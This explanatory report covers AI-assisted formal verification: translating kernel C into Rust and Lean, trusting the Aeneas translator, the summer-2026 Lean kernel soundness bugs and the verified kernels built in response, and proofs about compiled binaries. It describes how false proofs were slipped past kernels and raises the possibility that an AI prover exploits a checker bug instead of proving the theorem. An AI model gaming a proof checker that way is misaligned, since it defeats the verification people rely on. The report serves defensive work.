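Most of Linux is in C. For this code, Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, describes a four-stage process in which the company used language models at every stage:

1. Copy a piece of C out of the kernel so that it can run by itself.
2. Rewrite it in safe Rust.
3. Run both versions on the same generated inputs and compare the results.
4. Translate the Rust into Lean with Charon and Aeneas, and prove properties of it.

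The test case was a parser for the descriptions that USB cameras send to a computer. It goes through each description twice, first to count the entries and reserve memory, then to store them. Because of a flaw discovered in 2024, the second pass could store more entries than the first had counted and write outside the reserved memory. Attackers had used this flaw to unlock phones.

After the company fixed one mismatch, the C and Rust versions agreed on all 54,019 runs. This fuzzing campaign was short compared with the 105 million runs against lean-zip, and it gives weaker evidence than the proofs Kim and colleagues obtain with R2C2. Language models also helped build the test, which, unlike a proof, is not checked by a kernel.

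One disagreement between the versions led to a bug in the original. The parser calculates the size of a buffer by multiplying the image's width, height and bits per pixel as 32-bit integers, then dividing by 8. For an image of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels at 32 bits per pixel, the product is exactly 2³², which wraps around to 0. The company had compiled the C code without a setting that the kernel uses to define such wrapping. With the setting, both versions gave the same wrong size, so the fuzzer could not flag it. A faithful translation keeps the source's bugs. Another developer had reported this one ten days earlier.

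In Lean, the company proved that the Rust parser never has undefined behaviour, which safe Rust already mostly guarantees. It also proved that the first pass never counts fewer entries than the second pass stores, which rules out the cause of the 2024 flaw. An AI prover found a counterexample to the first version of this statement, which did not account for an overflow.

In August 2026 the company's proof that the parser never panics on a well-formed description was still missing four lemmas. The rewrite is known to be free of the memory error, but until someone proves those lemmas, it might still crash when a user connects a normal camera.

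### Signal Shot and Anneal

Signal Shot is a public project to verify the Signal messaging app's protocol and Rust code. Lean's June slides list Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean Focused Research Organization as partners. *Why Lean?* describes a plan to translate the Rust code into Lean with Aeneas and have AI prove it correct. Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal start from compiled machine code instead.

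Anneal, from a team at Google, extends the approach to unsafe Rust, which accounts for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software, according to the same slides. Developers write specifications in Lean inside the comments of their Rust code. If an unsafe operation is opaque to the tool, they can describe its effect in an axiom, which becomes part of the trusted base.

### Trusting a translator, or checking its output

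A mistake in Aeneas could lead to a valid proof about the wrong program. If Aeneas translated Rust's signed division as Lean's `/`, the same error as in the `average` example, Lean's kernel would accept theorems that were false for the Rust code. An AI model could make the same mistake, but it could not then prove its translation equivalent to the source.

| | AI translator with equivalence proof | Aeneas |
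|---|---|---|
| Work for each program | Translation and a proof that it is right | Translation only |
| A wrong translation | Fails the proof | May go unnoticed |
| Programs it can handle | Those whose equivalence a model can prove | Those that fit its rules |
| Trusted parts | Language semantics and import tools | Charon, Aeneas and hand-written models |

Aeneas translates by fixed rules, so testing it on one program provides evidence about how it translates others. A language model that has translated one program correctly may still fail on the next. Ho and colleagues write small tests in Rust, translate them with Aeneas, run both versions and compare the results. Using Aeneas also avoids the work of proving that the Rust and Lean versions of each program are equivalent.

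If an AI model translated Rust into Lean and the translation were proved equivalent to the original code, people would no longer have to trust Aeneas, but they would still have to trust a semantics of Rust and a tool like Charon.

*Corten* (Farka, Abate et al., 2026) defines such a semantics in Rocq for part of Rust and uses it to prove the memory safety of a 300-line memory allocator. Whether an equivalence proof based on a semantics like this one would be safer than trusting Aeneas depends on whether the semantics or Aeneas is easier to review and test.

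### Proofs about Aeneas itself

The remaining option is to make Aeneas a verified translator, with a proof that covers every program it accepts. *Sound Borrow-Checking for Rust via Symbolic Semantics (Long Version)* (2024) provides part of the theory. It proves that LLBC agrees with a lower-level language that has ordinary pointers, and that Aeneas's method of running programs on unknown values works as a borrow checker, accepting only programs that obey the borrow rules. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* treats this research as a guarantee that properties proved in Lean also hold for the original Rust.

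Pak, Willie and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Borrows in Rust*, tried to reproduce the borrow-checking proof in Rocq and found that its central lemma was false. According to the lemma, the state of a real run always matches the state of Aeneas's abstract run. Their counterexample is a program that passes a reference through a function and then borrows one field of the result. The real run records the new loan in the original value, while the abstract run records it in a copy, so the two states no longer match. This left the theorem unproved, but it did not show that Aeneas accepts bad programs. Pak and colleagues changed the rule for such loans and completed a proof of 23,980 lines.

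Their theorem covers a reduced version of LLBC, without loops or Rust's boxes (values stored on the heap). It concerns borrow checking and does not cover the translation into pure functions. Even a proof of that translation would apply to the published rules, which Aeneas, an OCaml program, might not follow exactly.

### What remains trusted

Ho and colleagues devote a section of their report to their assumptions. Anyone who relies on their theorems about SymCrypt has to trust the following:

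- Charon and Aeneas.
- The Lean specifications of the standards, and the theorem statements for SymCrypt's public functions.
- Lean's kernel, and two tactics, `native_decide` and `bv_decide`, that rely on compiled code.
- Hand-written models of Rust library functions and processor instructions. For 133 low-level operations, the team wrote 122 models in Rust, which it can test against real hardware, and described the other 11 with axioms.
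- The Rust compiler, which produces the machine code.
- The programs that call SymCrypt, which must meet the theorems' conditions.
- The operating system and hardware.

The theorems do not cover side channels, such as timing differences that might let an attacker infer a key. SymCrypt's developers test for those separately.

The Ethereum Foundation's *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) offers a more detailed model for such lists. It examines a claim that Lean proofs covered 62 processor instructions in SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. A tool had extracted SP1's rules for each instruction from Rust into Lean. Gunton explains why each of the four axioms and each type of condition in the theorems was there, and whether it was justified. Only 51 of the 62 instructions had complete, correct proofs.

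SP1 had a bug in JALR, an instruction that adds two numbers, sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 did not set that bit to zero, so if the sum was 1001, it failed instead of jumping to 1000. The theorem about JALR did not reveal the bug because it assumed that the sum was already divisible by 4, which excluded the inputs that failed. A standard test suite exposed the bug, and SP1's developers fixed it.

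Gunton also recommends recording exactly which version of the source code a proof covers, which the SP1 project had not done. For code like SymCrypt's, which engineers continue to optimise, the translation and proofs have to be rerun after every relevant change. Microsoft generates web pages that list the conditions, trusted models and remaining assumptions behind each theorem, so its developers can check these without reading Lean.

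## Lean's proof checker, proved consistent and translated into Rust with AI

Anyone who relies on the proofs about lean-zip or SymCrypt must trust Lean's kernel, which checks them. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to get a false proof past the kernel, which Kleppmann had thought virtually impossible with such a checker. Lean's developers repaired the kernel, and in October they released two new ones, con-leche and con-ron. Claude wrote con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent. AI then translated con-leche into Rust to produce con-ron, and a further proof connects the translation to the original.

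### The soundness bugs of summer 2026

Soundness bugs, which let a kernel accept a proof of something false, used to be rare in Lean. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper about a kernel of the same name, nobody reported one in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, over its whole release history.

Patrick Hulin, with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in Lean 4 that could get a bad proof accepted, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. Exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram (a program that builds definitions and proofs and sends them to the kernel) running in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) points out that such a program already had more direct ways to do this. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

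A more serious bug came to light a few days later. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture predicts that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof had no gaps marked `sorry`, and the official kernel accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix within an hour of the report. This bug did get past comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

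The mistake was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by the ways to build its members, and it is nested if it contains itself inside another such type. In this example, a tree may contain a labelled box that holds another tree:

```lean
inductive Box (label : Nat) (α : Type) where
  | mk : α → Box label α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
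  | node : Box 7 Tree → Tree
```

To process `Tree`, the kernel makes a special-purpose copy of `Box` for trees. The contents of a box don't mention its label, so the 7 disappeared from the copy and the kernel never checked it. A metaprogram could replace the 7 with something that was not a number, or not even a valid expression, and use it to prove `False`. Lean's front end would have rejected the replacement, but metaprograms can bypass the front end.

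The Collatz proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. This kernel did check the labels, but the version Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. When a proof took a field out of a record, that version left one part of an expression unverified. The false proof combined the two bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the place the official kernel ignored. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

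A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author, Mario Carneiro, had ported that part of the code.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the official kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, which found more programming mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them. The developers fixed the mistakes, added tests for the Collatz exploit and made the online version of comparator run nanoda by default. De Moura published a second postmortem, about the bug hunt, on 24 August.

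Some people suggested restricting metaprograms instead. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled proof files directly. The kernel has to reject bad definitions no matter which program sends them.

These events matter for AI-written proofs because a model that cannot prove a theorem might look for a kernel bug instead. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean Focused Research Organization, considers this danger theoretical so far. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

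### A kernel with a consistency proof

Breitner thought the real remedy was a kernel proved never to accept a false statement. Carneiro had spent years working towards such a proof for lean4lean, but the theory was unfinished.

On 30 July, Breitner therefore began with something closer to translation validation. Working with Claude, he modified nanoda to use set theory, a simpler logical system, to justify every step of every check. Each Lean expression e was represented by a set, written here as [e]. Whenever the checker simplified e to e′, it had to prove that [e] = [e′], and whenever it found that e had type t, it had to prove that [e] is a member of [t]. This would have guaranteed each accepted proof without any theorem about the checker as a whole.

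After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but it was too slow. Before applying a function to a value, for example, it had to work out again that the value belonged to the function's domain. Breitner abandoned the attempt, but one by-product survived, a tool that rebuilds any inductive type, including nested ones, from a few basic types and proves that the result follows the right rules.

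con-leche comes with one proof that covers every run. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, credits Claude with writing both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem concerns environments. An environment is the collection of definitions, axioms and theorems that a kernel has accepted. In outline, the theorem is:

```
for every environment E:
  con-leche accepts E  →  E has a model in set theory
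```

A model assigns a set to every type, and a member of that set to every expression of the type. It assigns the empty set to `False`. A proof of `False` would have to be assigned a member of the empty set, which has none, so con-leche's algorithm cannot accept such a proof. For the same reason, it cannot accept an environment with a contradictory axiom, like the mistyped one about a natural number below 0.

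The proof follows a model of Lean's type theory that Carneiro developed earlier, and it assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. If that assumption holds and the proof is correct, no programming mistake in con-leche's algorithm can make it accept a contradiction.

A kernel that rejected every proof would also satisfy the theorem, just as a translator that refused every program would satisfy Leroy's condition. Con-leche therefore has to be run on good proofs to show that it accepts them. It accepts all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds on eight threads. It executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on this task, so proving it consistent did not require making it slower. By comparison, lean4lean runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

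### From Lean to Rust and back

con-leche has the same gap between theorem and running program as lean-zip. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could make the compiled kernel accept a proof that the verified function would reject.

A fault in Lean's supporting code can make a false theorem look proved even if the kernel's logic is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The company used GPT-5.6 to find the fault in a low-level function that extracts substrings, and stresses that it is not a soundness bug in the kernel.

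To guard against faults in Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The rule-based translator Aeneas turned the Rust program back into Lean. A proof then established that the result refines con-leche's checking algorithm. For soundness, the important direction is that con-ron accepts only what con-leche's algorithm accepts:

```
con-ron accepts E
  →  con-leche's algorithm accepts E
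  →  E has a model in set theory
```

This is the same round trip as in lf-lean, except that it starts from Lean. People have to trust Aeneas, but not the AI model that wrote con-ron.

Suppose Lean's library for large integers returned a wrong product for two particular numbers. An attacker could write a proof that uses those numbers to make con-leche accept a false equation. con-ron would reject the proof because it multiplies the numbers with different code. To get the same false proof past both checkers, the attacker would need a second bug, in Rust's compiler or libraries, that also let it through. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both languages.

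This argument depends on how much code the two programs share. If Clang compiles the C code that Lean's compiler produces, LLVM compiles both kernels. A single LLVM bug could then affect both, though it probably would not make two differently structured programs accept the same invalid proof. If con-ron used the same C library as con-leche for large integers, the example above would also fail.

The translation does not protect against a mistake in the consistency theorem. If the definition of a model were wrong, the error would carry over to con-ron along with the algorithm.

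### Rechecking a proof with several kernels

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has had a command called `lake check` (Lake is Lean's build tool). It exports a finished project and checks it again with the official kernel, separately from the rest of Lean and inside a sandbox that limits what the process can do to the computer. With the option `--paranoid`, the command also runs four other kernels:

| Kernel | Language | What people or AI models have proved about it |
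|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Nothing comparable |
| nanoda | Rust | Nothing comparable |
| lean4lean | Lean | Parts of it are correct |
| con-leche | Lean | Every accepted environment has a model |
| con-ron | Rust | It refines con-leche's algorithm |

The stricter mode includes one more variant of the official kernel, built with a hardened memory allocator. If a bug corrupts memory, this variant stops with an error instead of possibly giving a wrong answer.

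A large test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI had written in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Claude to run the checks and published the results the same day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules, almost 62 gigabytes when exported. The official kernel and lean4lean both accepted every module, though Sutherland had to raise lean4lean's step limit for five of them. nanoda accepted the whole export in just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. The newest version of con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads.

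The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it uses a kind of inductive type they did not support. De Moura's recommended pairing of the two was therefore unavailable for the year's best-known Lean proof on the day it appeared. nanoda was a partial substitute, since it is also written in Rust and does not depend on Lean's compiler or runtime, but it has no proof like con-ron's. con-leche's newer version could handle the type, and Sutherland ran it in its verified mode. Each such extension must also be added to con-ron, along with its refinement proof, before the two can be used together again.

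The size of proofs is another obstacle. Sutherland estimates that con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory for the Riemann proof. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes running out of memory while trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company had asked the mathematician to look at. Anthropic then provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura admits that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects of this size. He wants more compact export files and kernels that recheck only what has changed.

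### Using the old kernel to check the new one

The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. If that kernel has a soundness bug, it might have accepted a false proof, so con-leche appears to depend on the program it is supposed to improve on.

Con-leche still depends on the official kernel, but only to check one fixed proof, the proof about con-leche itself. An attacker who later submits a false proof cannot change that one, whereas without con-leche any new Lean proof could exploit a bug in the official kernel. For the kernel to wrongly accept the proof about con-leche, that proof would have to exploit a bug too, and the July bugs required a metaprogram that deliberately sent the kernel something invalid. Claude could have produced such an exploit only on purpose or by an odd accident.

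Other kernels can check the same proof. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs many kernels on a common set of tests, has a test called "con-leche" that appears to consist of con-leche's own code and proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* shows that kiota, a kernel written from scratch in Rust, accepts this test in under three minutes. If the test contains the consistency proof, both kiota and the official kernel would have to have wrongly accepted it for the proof to be invalid.

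con-leche can also check its own proof, but success would say little, because a kernel that accepted everything would pass. A failure would be informative, since it would reveal either a bad proof or a valid one that con-leche cannot handle.

Cross-checking therefore weakens the objection but doesn't eliminate it, because some program always has to perform the first check, and people have to judge by other means whether that program works. The Arena now has 36 checkers, according to Breitner, so nobody has to rely on any particular one.

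### Why the logic must be assumed

Adding more kernels cannot remove the assumption that set theory is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes ordinary arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms.

A proof in Lean that a full Lean kernel is consistent has to assume something that cannot be proved in Lean. If con-leche accepted everything that Lean's rules allow, and someone proved its theorem in Lean without extra assumptions, they would have proved in Lean that Lean's own rules never lead to `False`. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that would mean Lean was inconsistent.

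A strong system can prove the consistency of a weaker one. For example, Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, uses Lean's type theory to prove the consistency of ZF, the standard set theory without the axiom of choice. The proof uses only two levels of Lean's hierarchy of types and the assumption that every statement is either true or false. Similarly, a kernel for a small enough part of Lean could be proved consistent in full Lean without outside assumptions, but it would reject proofs that needed the rest of Lean.

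The consistency of Lean as a whole rests on an assumption somewhat stronger than ordinary set theory. *Lean4Lean* cites an earlier proof that Lean is consistent if ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) remains consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals added. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Set theorists have worked with them for decades without finding a contradiction, which is evidence that they are consistent, but not a proof.

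Bresolin and Mamino (2026) write in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. The Riemann hypothesis can be written as such a statement, so a mathematician who already accepts that set theory makes no further logical assumption by accepting a correct Lean proof of the hypothesis.

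A contradiction in the set theory would also be much more serious than a bug in Lean, because it would undermine mathematics that has nothing to do with computers. The programming mistakes of July were a more ordinary risk, which con-leche's proof addresses directly.

### How independent the kernels are

If two kernels each have a 1% chance of accepting a given false proof, and their faults are independent, the chance that both accept it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But two programs for the same task may share faults. Reliability engineers often describe this with a common-cause model:

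```
P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²
```

Here p is the probability that one kernel fails, and β is the share of that probability due to causes common to both kernels. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, which is about eleven times what it would be if they failed independently.

| Share of common causes (β) | Probability that both kernels fail |
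|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 0.01 |

These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured p or β for Lean's kernels, but they show why adding kernels has limited value. If β is 0.1 and a third kernel shares the same common causes of failure, the probability that all three fail is still about 0.0010. Reducing β to 0.01 lowers the probability of joint failure far more than adding a third kernel does.

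Experiments with other software suggest there will be some overlap. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of 27 programs that students at two American universities had written separately from the same specification. They ran every program on the same million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their faults had been independent. The individual programs were very reliable, but some students had made equivalent mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem.

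Nested inductive types are a difficult part of a Lean kernel. Breitner thinks the theory behind them was always plausible, but the code involves complicated bookkeeping. lean4lean shared the official kernel's July bug in this part because Carneiro had copied the method. nanoda had neither that bug nor any of the mistakes that OpenAI's search uncovered. In this small sample, β is low for the pair of the official kernel and nanoda, and noticeably higher when the official kernel is paired with lean4lean.

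lean4lean's similarity to the official kernel will become an advantage once its proof is complete. A proof about a close copy is strong evidence about the original's algorithm, and de Moura writes that anyone trying to complete the proof would have found the July bug. In October he expected the proof within a few months. In early December, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the theory, but nobody had published it.

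The formula also leaves out deliberate attacks. It treats false proofs as if they were drawn at random, but the Collatz proof was designed to combine two unrelated bugs. If an attacker can search both programs for bugs, p is better understood as the probability that a kernel has any exploitable bug at the time, which is much higher than the chance that an ordinary proof triggers one. This is a strong reason to want a kernel with a proof, which lowers p, and to keep every kernel up to date.

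Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is sceptical of the whole approach. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker found a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He considers stored proofs unnecessary. Isabelle instead gives theorems a special data type, and the programming language ensures that only the functions for the rules of inference can create values of that type. Paulson also argues that systems with stored proofs are the ones that end up with complicated features in their kernels, such as Lean's inductive types.

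Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught the mistakes found with OpenAI's help. This partly answers Paulson, since a second kernel would have stopped those exploits, although they were found by an AI search rather than by a disagreement between kernels. Stored proofs also let a kernel run in a separate process from the program that produced the proof, which is valuable when the proof comes from an AI agent that may run arbitrary code. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, so its design does not remove the need to examine the kernel.

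### What all the kernels share

Even if every kernel accepts a proof, anyone who relies on the theorem has to trust the following:

- The statement. All the kernels check the same one, and none can tell whether it is what people meant.
- Lean's logic, and the set theory that the consistency proof assumes.
- The export. `lake check` writes the project out once and passes it to the kernels, so an exporter that changed a definition would mislead all of them. Sutherland reduced this risk for the Riemann proof by running lean4lean directly on the compiled modules, and by using con-leche to compare the exported theorems with the intended statements.
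- `lake check` itself, which runs the kernels and reports their verdicts.
- The operating system and hardware, and any parts of LLVM that the compilers have in common.

con-leche and con-ron also share the definition of a model, the consistency proof and the kernels that checked it. con-ron adds Aeneas, Charon and Rust's compiler and libraries.

Changes to Lean's logic also affect every kernel. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the logic to make kernels easier to write and review. A mistake in the new rules could appear in all five programs, even if people wrote them independently. Breitner therefore makes the same changes in con-leche and repairs its proof each time. If a new rule allowed a contradiction, the repair should fail before the rule reached users.

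## Proofs about compiled machine code instead of translated source

The con-ron proof is about Rust source code, so anyone who runs the program must trust Rust's compiler to produce the right machine code. In October and November 2026, three projects removed the compiler from the trusted base by proving theorems about compiled programs. Anthropic and Theorem, the company behind lf-lean, proved that parts of 123 open-source libraries never crash. Google DeepMind proved security properties of a program that uses Signal's messaging library. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 proved theorems about a Linux process from start to exit.

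A compiled program, or binary, is a file of numbers, many of which encode instructions for one type of processor. A proof assistant can store these numbers unchanged, so no rule-based tool or AI model has to translate the program. The proof assistant also needs a semantics of the processor, which defines what each instruction does.

A proof about compiled machine code covers the code that runs, which avoids a weakness of many AI-written proofs. For example, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had an AI model describe a software kit in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the result but point out that a proof of this kind verifies only its own Lean model and specification.

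### Two instructions, step by step

A processor's state consists of its memory, a few storage places called registers, and the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. Suppose a compiler turned the C function `average` into these two instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design:

| Address | Number in the file | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x1000 | 0x00B5053B | `addw a0, a0, a1` | Add a1 to a0 |
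| 0x1004 | 0x4015551B | `sraiw a0, a0, 1` | Shift a0 right by one bit |

The caller puts the two arguments in registers a0 and a1 and expects the result in a0. Slightly simplified, the semantics of the instructions is:

```
addw  a0, a0, a1:   a0 := wrap(a0 + a1)    pc := pc + 4
sraiw a0, a0, 1:    a0 := ⌊a0 / 2⌋         pc := pc + 4
```

Here `pc` is the program counter, `wrap` brings a sum back into the range of signed 32-bit integers, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Everything else stays the same. For the arguments −5 and 2, the states are:

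| | pc | a0 | a1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0x1000 | −5 | 2 |
| After `addw` | 0x1004 | −3 | 2 |
| After `sraiw` | 0x1008 | −2 | 2 |

C requires −1, because it rounds −1.5 towards zero. This imaginary compiler made the same mistake as the AI translator in the original `average` example. A proof about the C source would not reveal the mistake, but an attempt to prove that these two instructions return what C requires would fail. A correct compiler would insert two more instructions before the shift to add 1 to a negative sum, so that −3 becomes −2, which the shift halves to −1.

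Signed overflow is undefined in C, but the processor's semantics defines the result. When both inputs are 2,000,000,000, the two instructions always return −147,483,648. A proof about the binary therefore also covers whatever the compiler did in the cases that C leaves open.

Real programs execute far too many instructions for anyone to follow them one at a time. A standard method is to find an invariant, a property I of states that satisfies three conditions:

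```
I(start)
for every state s:   I(s) → I(step(s))
for every state s:   I(s) → s is not a crash
```

The first two conditions ensure that I holds in every state the program reaches, and the third ensures that none of those states is a crash. Finding I is the difficult part. It may have to describe where each piece of data is in memory at every point in the program, and a binary has few of the names and types that would help. It must also establish that the program never overwrites its own instructions, since these are in memory too.

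### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts from the observation that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, so the usual defences are no longer enough. Its specifications come from existing tests. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, continually fuzzes open-source libraries through entry points, short functions that take any sequence of bytes and pass it to the library. Claude proved, for 239 entry points, that no permitted input causes a crash:

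```
for every input x smaller than 64 MB:
  the program, run on x, exits normally
```

A normal exit rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

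This approach saved people from writing a specification for each of the 123 libraries, but the theorems are weak. An image library that returned a black picture for every file would satisfy its theorem as long as it did not crash. The theorems also do not cover functions that the entry points never call.

The binaries were for RISC-V processors, and the proofs rely on a model of the processor and of Linux. OpenNET's Russian-language report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives the total as about 180 million lines of Rocq. A binary of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the same total. The "billion lines" in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is probably a loose figure.

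OpenNET reports that while working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. Some had gone undetected for years. One bug, in the XML-parsing library libexpat, made the program write past the end of a buffer on certain inputs. Others were logic errors. A no-crash theorem cannot hold for a version with a crashing bug, so anyone still running an unrepaired version does not have the guarantee.

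Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the standard for the zlib format. This theorem goes beyond the absence of crashes, and it applies to code already in use, whereas people would have to adopt lean-zip as a replacement.

### A Linux process on x86

Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that few people run these libraries in the form they verified. Most computers use x86 or ARM processors. Programs on them usually rely on glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, while the verified binaries used musl, a smaller alternative.

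Zellic and V12 chose x86 and glibc for their work on formally verifying binaries. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) dates the start of the project to mid-September, about six weeks before its first release on 30 October. The project combines AI models with human experts. Its model of the processor and Linux is written in Lean.

glibc makes even a trivial program complicated. Before `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, an x86 program with glibc executes about ten times as many different instructions as a RISC-V program with musl. Part of the reason is that glibc selects, for certain functions, a version optimised for the processor it is running on. Leip compares two versions of `strcmp`, which checks whether two strings are the same. The glibc version for the project's processor has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, and the musl version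 for RISC-V has 14 instructions with four.

The published theorem covers every run of one program, from the system call that starts it to the one that ends it, including memory allocation, input and output. It guarantees that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. A run may instead crash or get stuck in glibc's start-up code, in which case the theorem only limits what the program can do before then, such as what it can print. A program that always crashed during start-up could therefore satisfy the theorem, but one successful run is enough to rule that out.

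The theorem also requires that the processor match the one in the project's test machine, that nothing outside the program interfere with it, and that Linux never refuse a request for memory. Because of this last condition, a program that crashed when memory ran out could still satisfy the theorem. R2C2 was stricter and rejected two Rust translations that stopped with an error in that situation.

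For now, the model covers only single-threaded programs that always load at the same address and contain their own copy of every library they use. Most Linux programs instead load glibc from a separate file when they start. Leip calls the release a research preview and believes it is the first published machine-checked proof about a complete run of such an x86 program.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

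Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal concern what an attacker can learn, which is harder to specify than the absence of crashes. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a system of AI agents that works in three stages:

1. An agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance, and people approve them.
2. A team of other agents searches for proofs without human help. The proofs use a semantics of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set found in most phones.
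3. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

Chaudhuri and colleagues call the third stage gatekeeping. It has the same purpose as Trivet's ban on changing the theorem statement.

The proofs cover two parts of Signal's protocol. PQXDH is the handshake in which two devices agree on a first shared secret, and the Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as the devices exchange messages. One property is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means the conversation becomes secret again once the devices have exchanged new keys after a theft.

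The agents produced two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can decrypt anything without the key, but the attacker may intercept, combine and resend messages. In a computational proof, the attacker is any efficient program that works on the actual bits, and the theorem puts an upper limit on its chance of success, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. The computational proofs cover messages, but only against attackers with ordinary computers, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). A symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future attacker with a quantum computer.

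#### What the theorems cover

The theorems are about the binary of a small command-line program, not the Signal app. The program uses libsignal, Signal's main library, to set up conversations between two people and exchange messages. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, side channels and key generation as outside the proof. Leaving out key generation matters because a phone that generated predictable keys would be insecure even if every theorem held. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but the proofs do not cover its software.

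Within these limits, Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the proofs as the first to connect the security of a widely used protocol to an implementation's unmodified code. Signal Shot plans to start from the Rust source instead.

#### The size of the proof and the trusted part

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and AArch64 semantics, a ratio of roughly 250 to 1.

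The web summary of DeepMind's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million lines", but Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, reported on the same day that DeepMind claimed more than six million. The lower figure is probably left over from an earlier count, though the two do not strictly conflict, since 6.5 million is also over three million.

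The work took four weeks, and the agents marked about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. Reading only the marked code is no problem for the proofs, but it could be for the trusted lines, because reviewers could miss a wrong specification that the agents had judged correct.

#### Testing the theorems with old bugs

The DeepMind team also tested whether its specifications were strong enough to exclude real bugs. It put two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago back into test binaries, and for each one the system produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. Such a proof is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the program secure, since an agent can fail because a proof is difficult.

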